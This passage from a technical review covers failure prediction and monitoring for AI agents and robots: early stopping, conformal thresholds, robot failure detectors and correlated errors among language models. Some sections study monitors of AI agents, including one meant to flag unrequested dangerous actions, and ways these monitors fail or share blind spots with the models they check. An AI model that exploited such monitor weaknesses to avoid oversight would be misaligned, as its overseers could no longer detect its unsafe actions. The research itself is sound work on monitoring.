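Precog-RM's scores are for complete runs, but they are much higher than other monitors' scores on complete runs. EarlyEval's within-task AUROC stayed below 0.58 at the end of SWE-rebench runs, and a monitor based on behaviour reached 0.656 on complete runs from Latent Programming Horizons. The most likely explanation for the gap is that Precog-RM has examples of success and failure at the same task it is judging. Simple classifiers fitted to those examples did nearly as well, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.95. The benchmarks also differ, so running Precog-RM on the coding tasks would make the comparison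 fairer.

A user with a new request has no labelled runs of it, but a developer who trains an agent by reinforcement learning often has the agent attempt each task 8 or 16 times. Gill and colleagues used a mid-run version of Precog-RM in this kind of training. They ended a run once Precog-RM predicted success or failure with enough confidence, and used the prediction as the reward. One setting cut training compute by 47.3%. The trained model then solved 31.9% of test tasks, compared with 35.0% after ordinary training and 20.8% before training. This setting therefore lost more than a fifth of the improvement, though the paper calls the performance comparable. A more cautious setting cut compute by 10.1% with no measurable loss in performance.

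### When stopping a run pays

Stopping a run that would have succeeded wastes everything spent on it so far. Liang and colleagues measure the net effect by cost per solved task:

new cost / old cost = (1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

Stopping runs early lowers the cost per solved task only if g > m + r, where g is the share of running costs that stopping avoids, m is the monitor's cost as a share of the original running costs, and r is the false alarm rate. Claude Opus 5 ranked runs better than any other monitor in the study, but on one benchmark it avoided 16.0% of the running costs while its fees added 44.9%. Its false alarms also lost 4.3% of the successes, so each solved task cost 35% more.

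StopLoss costs so little to run that m is close to zero. On SWE-bench Verified, it lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's cost per solved task by 4.5% and kept 99% of the successes. That saving comes from few decisions, since StopLoss correctly stopped only six of 119 failing runs. On SWE-bench Pro, a costlier benchmark, it lowered Luna's cost per solved task by 24.2% but stopped 28% of the runs that would have succeeded. The cost per solved task overstates the saving for an operator who needs those tasks done, because they would have to pay for them again.

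Limiting false alarms also requires test data. Two checks that each pass 98% of successful runs may together pass only 96%, so an operator has to test the checks together. Ruan and colleagues calculate that guaranteeing with 95% confidence that a monitor will let at least 99% of successful runs continue requires at least 299 successful test runs, even if the monitor stops none of them.

When many tasks are waiting, choosing which ones to run can help more than stopping bad runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counted the tasks solved. With 2 million tokens, Qwen3.6-35B solved 53 tasks when it took them in turn, and about 167 when they were ranked by another model's success rate and their average token use. Those averages came from the full set of recorded runs, which an operator with new tasks wouldn't have, so the real advantage would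 probably be smaller. In a similar test with Laguna-XS.2, adding a monitor that could stop runs at the fifth turn slightly reduced the number of tasks solved, but the difference was within the margin of error.

They then simulated better monitors to find out how good one would have to be. Stopping runs began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. Early monitors reach 0.50 to 0.55. On the SWE-rebench tasks, even a perfect monitor didn't help at budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens, probably because a policy that already picks promising tasks starts few hopeless runs for a monitor to stop. These thresholds don't apply to someone who needs one particular bug fixed, because they can't switch to an easier one.

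### Restarting and intervening

Restarting flagged runs indirectly tests whether a monitor's alarms depend on how a run is going. Suppose an agent solves a task 60% of the time, and a monitor flags some of its attempts regardless of how they are going. The flagged runs would have succeeded 60% of the time, the same rate as their replacements, so restarting them gains nothing. Restarting helps only if the flagged runs were less likely to succeed than other attempts at the same task.

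Wang and colleagues ran this experiment, though for a different purpose. With a target false alarm rate of 25%, restarting Qwen3.6-27B from scratch after each alarm raised its success rate from 66.6% to 66.8%. By this measure, FailFast's alarms contained very little information about the particular run, even after 20 steps. The test isn't conclusive, because an agent that solves some tasks nearly every time and fails the others nearly every time would gain little from restarts even with a perfect monitor. When the new attempt could also use the stopped run's code edits, the success rate rose to 71.8%, so nearly all of the gain came from the saved work.

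Shi and Assunção explain why alarms are a poor guide to retries. If an agent solves 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and attempts 50 of each, it fails 45 hard tasks and 5 easy ones. A monitor that recognises difficulty flags the 45 hard failures, and retrying them rescues 4.5 on average. Retrying the 5 easy failures it missed would also rescue 4.5 on average, with a ninth as many retries. Retrying makes sense after a bad run, but a task beyond the agent's ability needs a stronger model or a person. An operator can't tell which response is needed from an alarm that mostly measures difficulty.

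Interrupting a run to give advice can make it fail. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) had a critic model interrupt agents it expected to fail. According to a summary by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, a critic that predicted failures well on recorded runs could still lower the success rate by disrupting runs that would have succeeded. In one set of runs by Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, a question-answering test, the interruptions turned 7 failures into successes but caused 11 runs to fail that would have succeeded. One question asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, and the agent immediately gave the right answer, "Gweilo". After three interruptions, it answered in Chinese characters and got the question wrong.

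A critic that predicts failures well can still lower the success rate if its advice is harmful. Suppose 80 of 100 runs would succeed without a critic. A critic that flags 70% of failing runs and 20% of successful ones interrupts 14 runs that would have failed and 16 that would have succeeded. If its advice rescues 20% of the first group and breaks 30% of the second, about 3 more runs succeed and about 5 more fail.

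For research agents, Li and colleagues found that it was better to wait until a run ended before intervening. They compared making the agent reflect whenever its confidence dropped during a run with letting it finish, then restarting it if its final confidence was below 90% and telling it that its previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy for both models tested and on all three benchmarks. The operator has to let every failing run finish, but can then act on a signal with an AUROC of 0.85 instead of 0.60.

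## Do predictors catch kinds of failure they were not trained on?

Predictors usually keep some of their accuracy when the task changes. It is much less clear whether they catch types of failure they were not trained on, because almost every test changes the task but not the type of failure.

Suppose a warehouse robot sometimes drops boxes, and a monitor learns what a slipping box looks like. If the robot starts carrying bottles and drops those, the monitor has a reasonable chance of detecting the failure, because only the task is new. If the robot instead starts putting boxes on the wrong shelf, that is a new kind of failure, and there is no obvious reason the monitor would detect it, since the robot is holding each box firmly.

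Two earlier results for language models fit this distinction. One predictor's ranking carried over from MMLU to TriviaQA, where models still usually fail because they don't know a fact. A trivia probe's ranking did not carry over to GSM8K, where models are more likely to make mistakes in their working. But moving from trivia to maths changes both the topic and the type of failure, so the second result can't show which change was responsible.

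### Why nobody can guarantee accuracy on new cases

An app might classify mushrooms as edible or inedible from photographs, and a failure predictor might be trained on thousands of the app's answers about European species. A user in Japan then photographs 100 mushrooms of a species new to both the app and the predictor, and the app labels all of them edible.

Suppose an app labels 100 photographs of one species "edible". If the species is edible, all 100 answers are right, and if it is poisonous, all 100 are wrong. The predictor's scores are the same in both cases because the photographs, the answers and the app's activations are the same. If the predictor flags 30 answers, it wrongly flags 30% of the right answers when the species is edible and catches 30% of the wrong ones when it is poisonous. Any change to the predictor that raises one rate raises the other by the same amount.

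Without labels for the new cases, a predictor needs an assumption that connects them to the old ones, however many unlabelled examples it has. A common one is that the mix of cases changes but cases that look alike still fail equally often. Say a camera system misreads 5% of number plates by day and 20% at night, and a new site gets 80% of its traffic at night. The expected error rate there is 17%. That estimate is wrong if the new site has worse street lighting, and it doesn't account for fog if the old site never had any.

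Whether a predictor works under distribution shift depends on which assumption it makes and how often that assumption holds.

### Learning from failures or from successes

Robotics researchers train monitors in two main ways. A monitor can learn to tell recorded failures from recorded successes, which works if future failures resemble the recorded ones. Or it can learn only what success looks like and flag departures from it, which works if future successes resemble the recorded successes and future failures do not.

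Recorded failures are scarce. In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on videos of four robot tasks, labelled with the current phase of the task and any failures. Increasing the number of labelled runs from 52 to 100 raised its accuracy at naming the phase only from 93.1% to 93.6%. Its average precision at detecting failures (roughly, the share of alarms that are real, averaged over different levels of the share of failures caught) rose from 45.9% to 72.0%. The monitor learned the normal course of a task from about 50 runs but still needed more examples of failure.

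Successes are easier to collect than failures, especially for robots that learn by imitating people, because the demonstrations they learn from are nearly all successes. But successes alone don't show how far a run can depart from normal before it fails. Suppose a robot has to put a square block on a peg, and in every recorded success the block ends up within two degrees of level. If a new run leaves the block tilted by five degrees, the monitor can tell that the run is unusual but not whether it failed, because the recorded successes are consistent with a task that tolerates three degrees and with one that tolerates ten. One labelled failure at five degrees would show that a tilt of that size is too much.

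What counts as a departure also depends on what the monitor measures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) develops two monitors that need no failure data. One, called STAC, looks for erratic behaviour by checking whether the robot's successive plans agree. The other uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is making progress on its task. A robot that moves smoothly and consistently towards the wrong object would probably pass the consistency check, so a monitor trained without failures can still miss some types of them.

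### A monitor that trains on no failures

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues built FAIL-Detect, a monitor for robots that learn from demonstrations (*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, 2025). These robots plan a short series of movements, carry out the first few, then look again and replan.

At each new plan, FAIL-Detect turns the latest camera images and joint positions into a single score. Xu and colleagues compared nine ways to do this. Their own, called logpZO, trains a network to transform observations from successful runs into random noise with a standard bell-shaped distribution. Observations like those in training end up at a typical distance from the centre, and unfamiliar ones tend to end up farther out. If Z is the transformed observation, the score is its squared length:

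score = ‖Z‖²

Another method, RND, uses successful runs to train one network to copy the outputs of another, which has fixed random weights. The copy is usually less accurate on inputs it wasn't trained on, so the method uses the difference between the two networks' outputs as its score.

To set the alarm threshold, the researchers run the robot and keep the successful runs. They compute the average score at each moment, μₜ, and add a margin, hₜ:

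alarm at time t if score > μₜ + hₜ

The threshold changes during the run because some moments score as more unusual than others even when nothing is wrong. For example, a gripper closing on an object may always score higher than an arm moving through empty space.

The margin comes from conformal prediction, a method for setting thresholds with a known error rate. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) describe a version for robot runs in *ReAP*. They use 30% of the successful runs to estimate the average score and its usual spread at each moment. For each remaining successful run, they record the largest amount by which the score exceeded the average for that moment, measured in units of that moment's spread.

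Suppose there are 39 of these peaks and the operator wants at most 10% false alarms. The rule is to sort the peaks and use the one in position k, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

Here n is the number of peaks, α is the allowed false alarm rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 39 and α = 0.1, k is 36, so the threshold is the 36th smallest peak. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 40 places when all the peaks are ranked together. The top four places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 4 in 40, or 10%. With fewer than 19 runs, no finite threshold can guarantee a 5% false alarm rate.

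Like StopLoss, this method uses the highest score in each run to account for repeated checks. With a 1% chance of a false alarm at each of 100 independent steps, 63% of successful runs would trigger at least one. Liu and colleagues also tested thresholds that controlled false alarms separately at each step. For one robot, these moved the average alarm from 45% to 15% of the way through failed runs, counting a missed failure as 100%, but balanced accuracy fell from 74.4% to 61.8%.

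The conformal guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of calibration runs, so a particular threshold may have a false alarm rate somewhat above the target. It holds only if new successes come from the same conditions as the old ones, and a distribution shift changes those conditions.

### How well it worked

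Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. When the best-performing score was chosen for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. An operator has to pick a score before seeing the results, so their accuracy would probably be a little lower. LogpZO was the most consistent score, ranking in the top three in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons.

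FAIL-Detect trains on no failures, so every failure type is new to it. In the peg task alone, the block sometimes slipped from the gripper early or late, or ended up tilted on the peg. These results are some of the best evidence that a monitor can catch kinds of failure it was not trained on, though mostly on tasks it was trained on. In the paper's examples, the score jumped when something visibly went wrong, such as the block slipping, so the monitor was often detecting a failure as it happened rather than predicting it.

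The researchers also changed the conditions. In simulation they moved the camera up by 10 cm partway through a run, and thresholds set on ordinary successful runs still worked. On the real robot they crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or replaced the white and grey towels in the spill task with a green one. Most of the scores did worse there with the ordinary thresholds. At times the monitors flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones, since a change like the green towel was unusual whether or not the robot cleaned up the spill.

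Setting new thresholds from successful runs with the crumpled or green towel helped, but a robot that usually fails under new conditions produces few successes to calibrate with. Xu and colleagues suggest that the successful runs flagged as failures were often slow and jerky, and should perhaps count as failures. That may be reasonable for some jobs, but changing the definition of failure after seeing the alarms would make almost any monitor look better.

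The learned scores also sometimes relied more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images. A monitor that uses such scores could miss failures visible only in the images.

### Do recorded failures help on new tasks?

ReAP, Liu and colleagues' monitor, does learn from failures. One part estimates the risk of failure from the current camera images. Another predicts how the scene will look to the first part after the robot's next movements, and estimates the risk then. Either part can raise an alarm. In training, the risk label rises steadily from zero to one over each failed run, so nobody has to mark the moment when the run went wrong.

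Their comparison includes monitors of both kinds. The base model was OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The researchers trained the monitors on seven of ten simulated household tasks and tested them on the other three. The table compares the monitors' balanced accuracy in that test with their balanced accuracy in an earlier test, for which they trained on all ten tasks.

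| Monitor | Learns from failures? | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND | No | 71.5% | 66.1% |
| LogpZO | No | 53.1% | 59.2% |
| FIPER | No | 80.8% | 60.0% |
| SAFE-MLP | Yes | 68.7% | 65.3% |
| SAFE-LSTM | Yes | 52.8% | 63.2% |
| ReAP | Yes | 77.0% | 67.7% |

ReAP scored highest on unseen tasks, but it led RND by only 1.6 points, and its score varied by about 7 points between repetitions. Using recorded failures gave no clear advantage on unseen tasks. FIPER, the best monitor on familiar tasks, scored more than 20 points lower on unseen ones. Two monitors scored higher on unseen tasks than on familiar ones, probably because of noise and the choice of the three tasks.

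Liu and colleagues replaced the SAFE monitors' original labels, which mark every moment of a failed run as a failure, with their own rising labels. The monitors might have done better with the original labels. On the familiar tasks, SAFE-MLP reached a balanced accuracy of 79.7% with them, higher than ReAP's. But its alarms came late, on average 92.5% of the way through failed runs, again counting missed failures as 100%.

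These unseen-task figures also depend on successful runs of the new tasks, which the researchers used to set the thresholds. Someone using a robot for a job for the first time has no such runs.

ReAP worked somewhat better on a new robot policy than on new tasks. After training on OpenVLA's runs, it had a balanced accuracy of 81.8% on runs by another policy, π0, compared with 86.5% after training on π0's own runs. When trained on π0's runs and tested on OpenVLA's, it scored 67.6%, compared with 77.0% after training on OpenVLA's own runs. The tasks stayed the same, and the thresholds came from the original policy, so setting them required no successful runs by the new policy. Language-model predictors also transferred well to new base models, though ReAP's performance fell more.

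The comparison on familiar tasks doesn't favour one strategy either. With π0, all six monitors in the table had balanced accuracies between 86.2% and 87.4%. With a policy called Fast-WAM, ReAP reached 77.9%, while the others, including the two that also learned from failures, ranged from 55.9% to 63.6%. ReAP's design seems to have mattered more with Fast-WAM than its access to failures.

### New tasks, new combinations and new skills

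"Unseen task" can mean a slightly different instruction or a movement that the monitor has never watched. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, separate these cases. Their monitor, VLA-TuG, reads the activations of the robot's policy. They tested it on 218 simulated tasks with a policy called GR00T-N1.7 and held out tasks in three ways:

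- In the new-task test, the held-out tasks could use the same skills and combinations of features as the training tasks.
- In the new-signature test, every part of a held-out task was familiar, but the combination was new. A signature here means a task's skill, target object, landmark, spatial relation and length, not a pattern of failure.
- In the new-skill test, a whole type of movement was missing from training, such as pushing buttons or stacking objects.

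Gemini 3.5 Flash used video of each failed run to label when the failure began and which of ten types it was. An alarm counted as a catch only if it came at or before the start of the failure. The scores below are catch rates, in percent, averaged over false alarm rates from 0 to 40%, so random alarms would score about 20.

| Monitor | Familiar tasks | New task | New signature | New skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
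| VLA-TuG | 67.0 to 67.9 | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 62.5 to 64.7 | 40.4 | 41.2 | 30.1 |
| SAFE-MLP | 53.7 to 59.3 | 42.3 | 46.2 | 23.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64.4 to 71.2 | 30.6 | 22.3 | 15.9 |

Every monitor did much worse on unseen tasks. The Mahalanobis monitor, which measures whether the current activations are closer to those of past successes or past failures, was among the best on familiar tasks but fell below 20 on new skills. An operator who chose a monitor by its results on familiar tasks might well have chosen this one.

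VLA-TuG has a clear lead only on new skills. The paper reports a 14% improvement over SAFE-LSTM on new signatures, but SAFE-MLP was less than one point behind VLA-TuG. On a real robot, with one of eight tasks held out at a time, VLA-TuG scored 25.8 and SAFE-LSTM scored 25.1, both only slightly better than random alarms.

The new-skill result may be partly due to how the researchers labelled the training data. VLA-TuG learns only from the part of a failed run before the failure begins, because the researchers reasoned that later moments teach a monitor what failure looks like, not what leads up to it. When they instead labelled every moment of each failed run as a failure, VLA-TuG's score on new skills fell from 39.0 to 21.6.

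None of these tests removes a particular type of failure from the training data. Leaving out button-pushing probably removes most failed button presses, but the new-skill score averages over eight skills, so any effect on catching those failures is hard to see. The published data would allow a direct test. About 37% of the 1,258 failures in the simulated tasks involved the wrong object, such as picking up a cup when told to pick up a bowl. Someone could remove those runs from training, keep all the tasks, and measure how many wrong-object failures the monitor still catches.

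VLA-TuG also predicts which type of failure is coming, but these predictions transferred to new skills less well than its alarms did. Its accuracy, averaged over failure types, was 33.6% on familiar tasks and 20.3% on new skills, compared with 14.3% for random guessing. It had been trained on all of these failure types.

### What happens to the thresholds

Podolinsky and colleagues also checked whether false alarm targets still hold when the task changes. They compared conformal thresholds with a method called Learn then Test, which takes targets for both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. It statistically tests each possible threshold against both targets on the calibration runs and accepts only those that pass both tests. With 90% confidence, every accepted threshold meets both targets on runs similar to the calibration runs. If no threshold passes, the method returns none.

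These are the average results for VLA-TuG's scores over 14 repetitions of the experiment:

| Threshold method | False alarms, familiar | False alarms, unseen | Caught early, familiar | Caught early, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 10% target | 9.3% | 15.6% | 53.4% | 35.3% |
| Conformal, 20% target | 19.2% | 37.2% | 72.9% | 61.8% |
| Learn then Test, 20% target | 10.4% | 15.5% | 58.1% | 37.0% |

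With the conformal method's false alarm target set at 20%, the monitor wrongly flagged 37.2% of successful runs on unseen tasks. The paper recommends Learn then Test because that method met its false alarm target on unseen tasks in 71% of the repetitions that produced a threshold, compared with 21% for the conformal method.

Most of that advantage seems to come from a cautious threshold. Learn then Test was set to allow at most 20% false alarms but produced only 10.4% on familiar tasks, so the rate could rise without exceeding the limit. A conformal threshold with a 10% target gave almost the same false alarm and catch rates. The comparison is rough because Learn then Test found no acceptable threshold in half of the repetitions. That result is still useful, because an operator can learn from it that the monitor isn't good enough for the job.

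The paper also turns the two targets into a minimum probability that an alarm is real. With a 35% catch rate and a 20% false alarm rate, that minimum is 70.7% in these data, where about 58% of runs were failures. For a robot that fails in 10% of its runs, the same two rates guarantee only that at least 16% of alarms are real. Alarms can therefore be less trustworthy on a new task that is easier, even if the monitor's catch rate and false alarm rate don't change.

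### Failures that stop early

Recorded failures can be misleading even when the task is familiar. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) breaks a policy's activations into features that correspond to facts such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper about to close". A monitor then tracks when these features appear and disappear. It detected failures of a policy called π0.5 in simulation with an AUROC of 0.991.

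On a real robot, the same approach scored 0.70 for putting a pot and its lid on a stove and 0.60 for stacking cups. The robot made few attempts, and both margins of error include 0.5. The best version of the monitor that the researchers had fixed in advance scored higher, at 0.84 and 0.70. It caught 8 of the 11 stove failures, with one false alarm.

In the cup task, the robot had to stack two cups inside a third. The best version of the monitor caught every attempt that failed on the second cup and none that failed on the first. According to the paper, the attempts that failed on the first cup ended before reaching any state the monitor had learned. These results come from only a handful of attempts, but the split is so clean that the average catch rate describes the monitor poorly.

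Ahmed and colleagues attribute the weak results on the real robot to the recordings rather than the number of attempts. An operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9% to 14% of the frames in failed runs showed the failure. In the OpenVLA simulations, where nobody stopped failing attempts, the share was 64% to 66%. When the researchers cut the OpenVLA data down to the number of attempts on the real robot, the median AUROC was still between 0.86 and 1.00.

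This also suggests that scores from simulation overstate how well a monitor can warn of failures. A simulated robot may keep moving for a long time after dropping a bowl, and if the monitor flags the failure late in that period, its detection can still count as a success. A careful human operator would stop the robot sooner.

### Leaving out a failure type

A study of computer crashes did hold out failure types. Dória and Campos (2026), in *Understanding Online Failure Prediction in Linux Through Complementary Multi-View Explainability*, used data from computers running the Linux operating system in which researchers had deliberately planted faults. Software recorded 371 measurements every second, such as memory use and disk activity. The training data had 42 failures of five types: 16 memory failures, 11 processor failures, 6 crashes, 6 kernel failures and 3 hangs. (The kernel is the core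 of the operating system.)

For each type of failure, the researchers chose a few measurements that tended to go wrong before it. The detector compares these measurements with their values on a healthy computer and computes a weighted average of the differences for each type. It raises an alarm if the highest of the five averages stays above a threshold for five seconds. The type with the highest average is the provisional diagnosis.

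They trained everything on computers doing heavy calculation, then tested it on computers doing other work:

| Work the computer was doing | Failures caught | Caught failures with the right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy calculation (training) | 95.2% | 100% |
| Mostly disk access | 91.1% | 34.1% |
| Mostly memory access | 94.0% | 46.8% |

The false alarm rate on the new workloads was below 1%, partly because the researchers used healthy computers running those workloads to reset the detector's thresholds and baseline values. Healthy runs are easy to collect on a computer, but much harder to collect on a robot that has just started a difficult job.

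Diagnosis did far worse than detection when the workload changed. For example, heavy disk use made processor and kernel failures look like memory failures, but they still looked like failures, which is enough for detection.

Dória and Campos then removed one failure type at a time from the training data and tested the classifier on the missing type. It got 0 of 42 right. This was inevitable because the classifier can't output a label it wasn't trained on, so the score is not strong evidence that monitors can't handle new types of failure. The wrong answers are more informative. The classifier labeled all three hangs as memory failures and 88% of the memory failures as kernel failures, so the unfamiliar types did at least resemble familiar ones.

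The paper doesn't report whether the detector would still have raised an alarm without the measurements chosen for hangs. Dória and Campos think it might, because many failures share general signs of stress. Their data and code are public, so someone could remove those measurements, run the detector on the three hangs and see whether the other four averages cross the threshold. Even if they did, the alarm might come late. Typical signs of trouble appeared 215 seconds before a processor failure but only 38 seconds before a hang, so the warning time for known failures is a poor guide to that for a new one.

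### When a text classifier learns the wrong rule

Language models trained to classify text also apply part of what they learn to tasks they were not trained on. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models to answer yes-or-no questions about a text with a single token. In one training set of conversations, some users wanted help with a cyberattack. The test was to judge, from records of AI agents at work, whether the agent had done something dangerous that nobody had requested.

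Training on the cyberattack conversations gave 75% of the improvement that came from training on agent records directly:

share of the gain = (AUROC after related training − AUROC before) / (AUROC after direct training − AUROC before)

The cyberattack data transferred better than the other datasets tested, both related and unrelated, which included chemical weapons requests and film reviews. It also helped when combined with agent records, and performance was still improving at 14 cyberattack examples for every agent record.

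This is more encouraging than the robot results, perhaps because the classifier starts from a language model that has already learned a good deal about both subjects. It also receives a written question that specifies what to look for, whereas a robot monitor usually has to learn what counts as a failure from its training runs alone.

But Martin and Roger describe two ways in which fine-tuning sometimes made the models answer the wrong question. In "overflowing", a model trained to flag cyberattacks learned a broader rule and also flagged chemical weapons requests and misinformation, although the question was only about cyberattacks. In "sticking", the researchers kept the same kind of conversation but changed the question to whether the user was French. The model still answered yes to the harmful conversations, though it had answered the new question correctly before training.

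Overflowing could even help someone who wants to catch unfamiliar failures, though it would also cause more false alarms. Sticking is worse, because if an operator discovered a new type of failure and added it to the monitor's instructions, the monitor would keep checking for the old one. Further training on ordinary instructions largely fixed both problems and only slightly reduced accuracy on the original task.

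## Why do different models fail on the same inputs?

A failure predictor that works well on new tasks will still miss the errors it would have made itself. Two models can make the same errors without sharing any code or data, because some inputs are hard for all models. Language models are also trained on similar data and fine-tuned in similar ways, which probably adds to the overlap. On popular tests, when two models both answer wrongly, they pick the same wrong option far more often than chance would predict, and this is most common among accurate models.

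Software engineers worked out much of the theory in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical programs safer by writing each one several times.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. The system runs every version and uses the majority's output. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million. Language models can now write the extra versions cheaply, and people are experimenting with the method again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

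Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether failures are independent. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

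The programs rarely failed. Six never did, and the average program failed about 700 times in the million tests. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have been expected to fail together on about 127 tests. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. These two would have been expected to fail together about twice by chance, but they did so 325 times.

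Some of the students had made the same mistake. One task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do by measuring the angle at one of the points. More than one student tested for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees, the angle when the chosen point lies between the other two. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment.

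Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that groups of three of these programs, voting by majority, were still about ten times as reliable on average as single programs. However, some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

### The difficulty model

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, show that programs can fail together even if their authors work entirely independently. They define the difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), as the share of all the programs people might write for the job that fail on x. For any given input, two separately written programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². But nobody knows in advance which input will come next, so the joint failure rate is an average over all inputs:

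P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average over inputs, and Var is the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. If failures were independent, there would be only the squared average, so the variance is the excess.

Suppose 90% of inputs are easy and 10% are hard:

| Inputs | Share of inputs | One program fails | Both programs fail |
|---|---|---|---|
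| Easy | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard | 10% | 91% | 82.8% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 8.3% |

Each program fails on 10% of inputs. If they failed independently, both would fail on 1% of inputs, but both actually fail on 8.3%. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, and the other program fails 83% of the time. If the second program is used to check the first, it has the right answer for only 17% of the first one's errors.

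If every input instead had a 10% failure rate, the variance would be zero and both programs would fail on exactly 1% of inputs.

Better programs can have more overlap in their errors. Suppose developers fix every failure on the easy inputs. Each program now fails on 9.1% of inputs instead of 10%, but when one fails, the other also fails 91% of the time instead of 83%. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs less diverse.

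### Making programs fail differently

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model to programs that developers build by deliberately different methods. An input can then have one difficulty for programs built by method A and another for those built by method B:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In the example above, suppose the tenth of inputs that is hard for one program doesn't overlap with the tenth that is hard for the other. Each program still fails on 10% of inputs, but both fail on only 0.19%, compared with 1% if their failures were independent.

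Airbus used this approach in the flight control software of the A320, according to Littlewood and colleagues. It works only to the extent that different inputs are hard for different methods. With language models, people usually try to achieve this by using a checker from a different company.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on HuggingFace's Open LLM Leaderboard and 71 on HELM, Stanford's leaderboard. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong option.

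On HELM, where every question has four options, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random errors. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random errors.

The difficulty model explains why two models both fail, but not why they give the same wrong answer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, separate the two:

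P(same wrong answer | at least one is wrong) = P(both wrong | at least one is wrong) × P(same answer | both wrong)

Kim and colleagues' main figures measure the last factor. It matters for checking because when two models give different wrong answers, their disagreement at least shows that something is wrong.

Newer tests also find that different models give the same wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some confident wrong answers on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. That comparison used only 46 questions, and not all of its results were statistically significant.

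Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find which pairs of models agreed most. A typical pair here means two models of average accuracy from different companies. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, the two models also have different base architectures.

| | HuggingFace | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of a typical pair when both are wrong | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
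| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

On HELM, accuracy matters about six times as much as company, and choosing a checker from another company lowers the expected agreement by only about 2 points. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, company and architecture each matter somewhat more than accuracy, perhaps because that leaderboard includes many fine-tuned versions of the same few models.

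Models released under different company names may not be different models. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. For comparison, two Llama models, one built on the other, matched on 97%. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the Google and Writer models, but separate training seems unlikely to produce such close agreement. The two may have a common origin, or the leaderboard may have mixed up their results.

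### How shared errors distort a judge's scores

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for marking the others. A judge of this kind gives credit for any wrong answer it shares and none for a right answer it doesn't know:

judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(same wrong answer) − P(model right, judge wrong)

Here is how a judge with 80% accuracy might mark two other models:

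| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Model right, judge wrong | 5% | 13% |
| Model and judge give the same wrong answer | 9% | 4% |
| Judged accuracy | 64% | 81% |

The judge shrinks a real 30-point gap to 17 points. Kim and colleagues found this pattern on both leaderboards. Judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company or with the same architecture, and underrated stronger ones.

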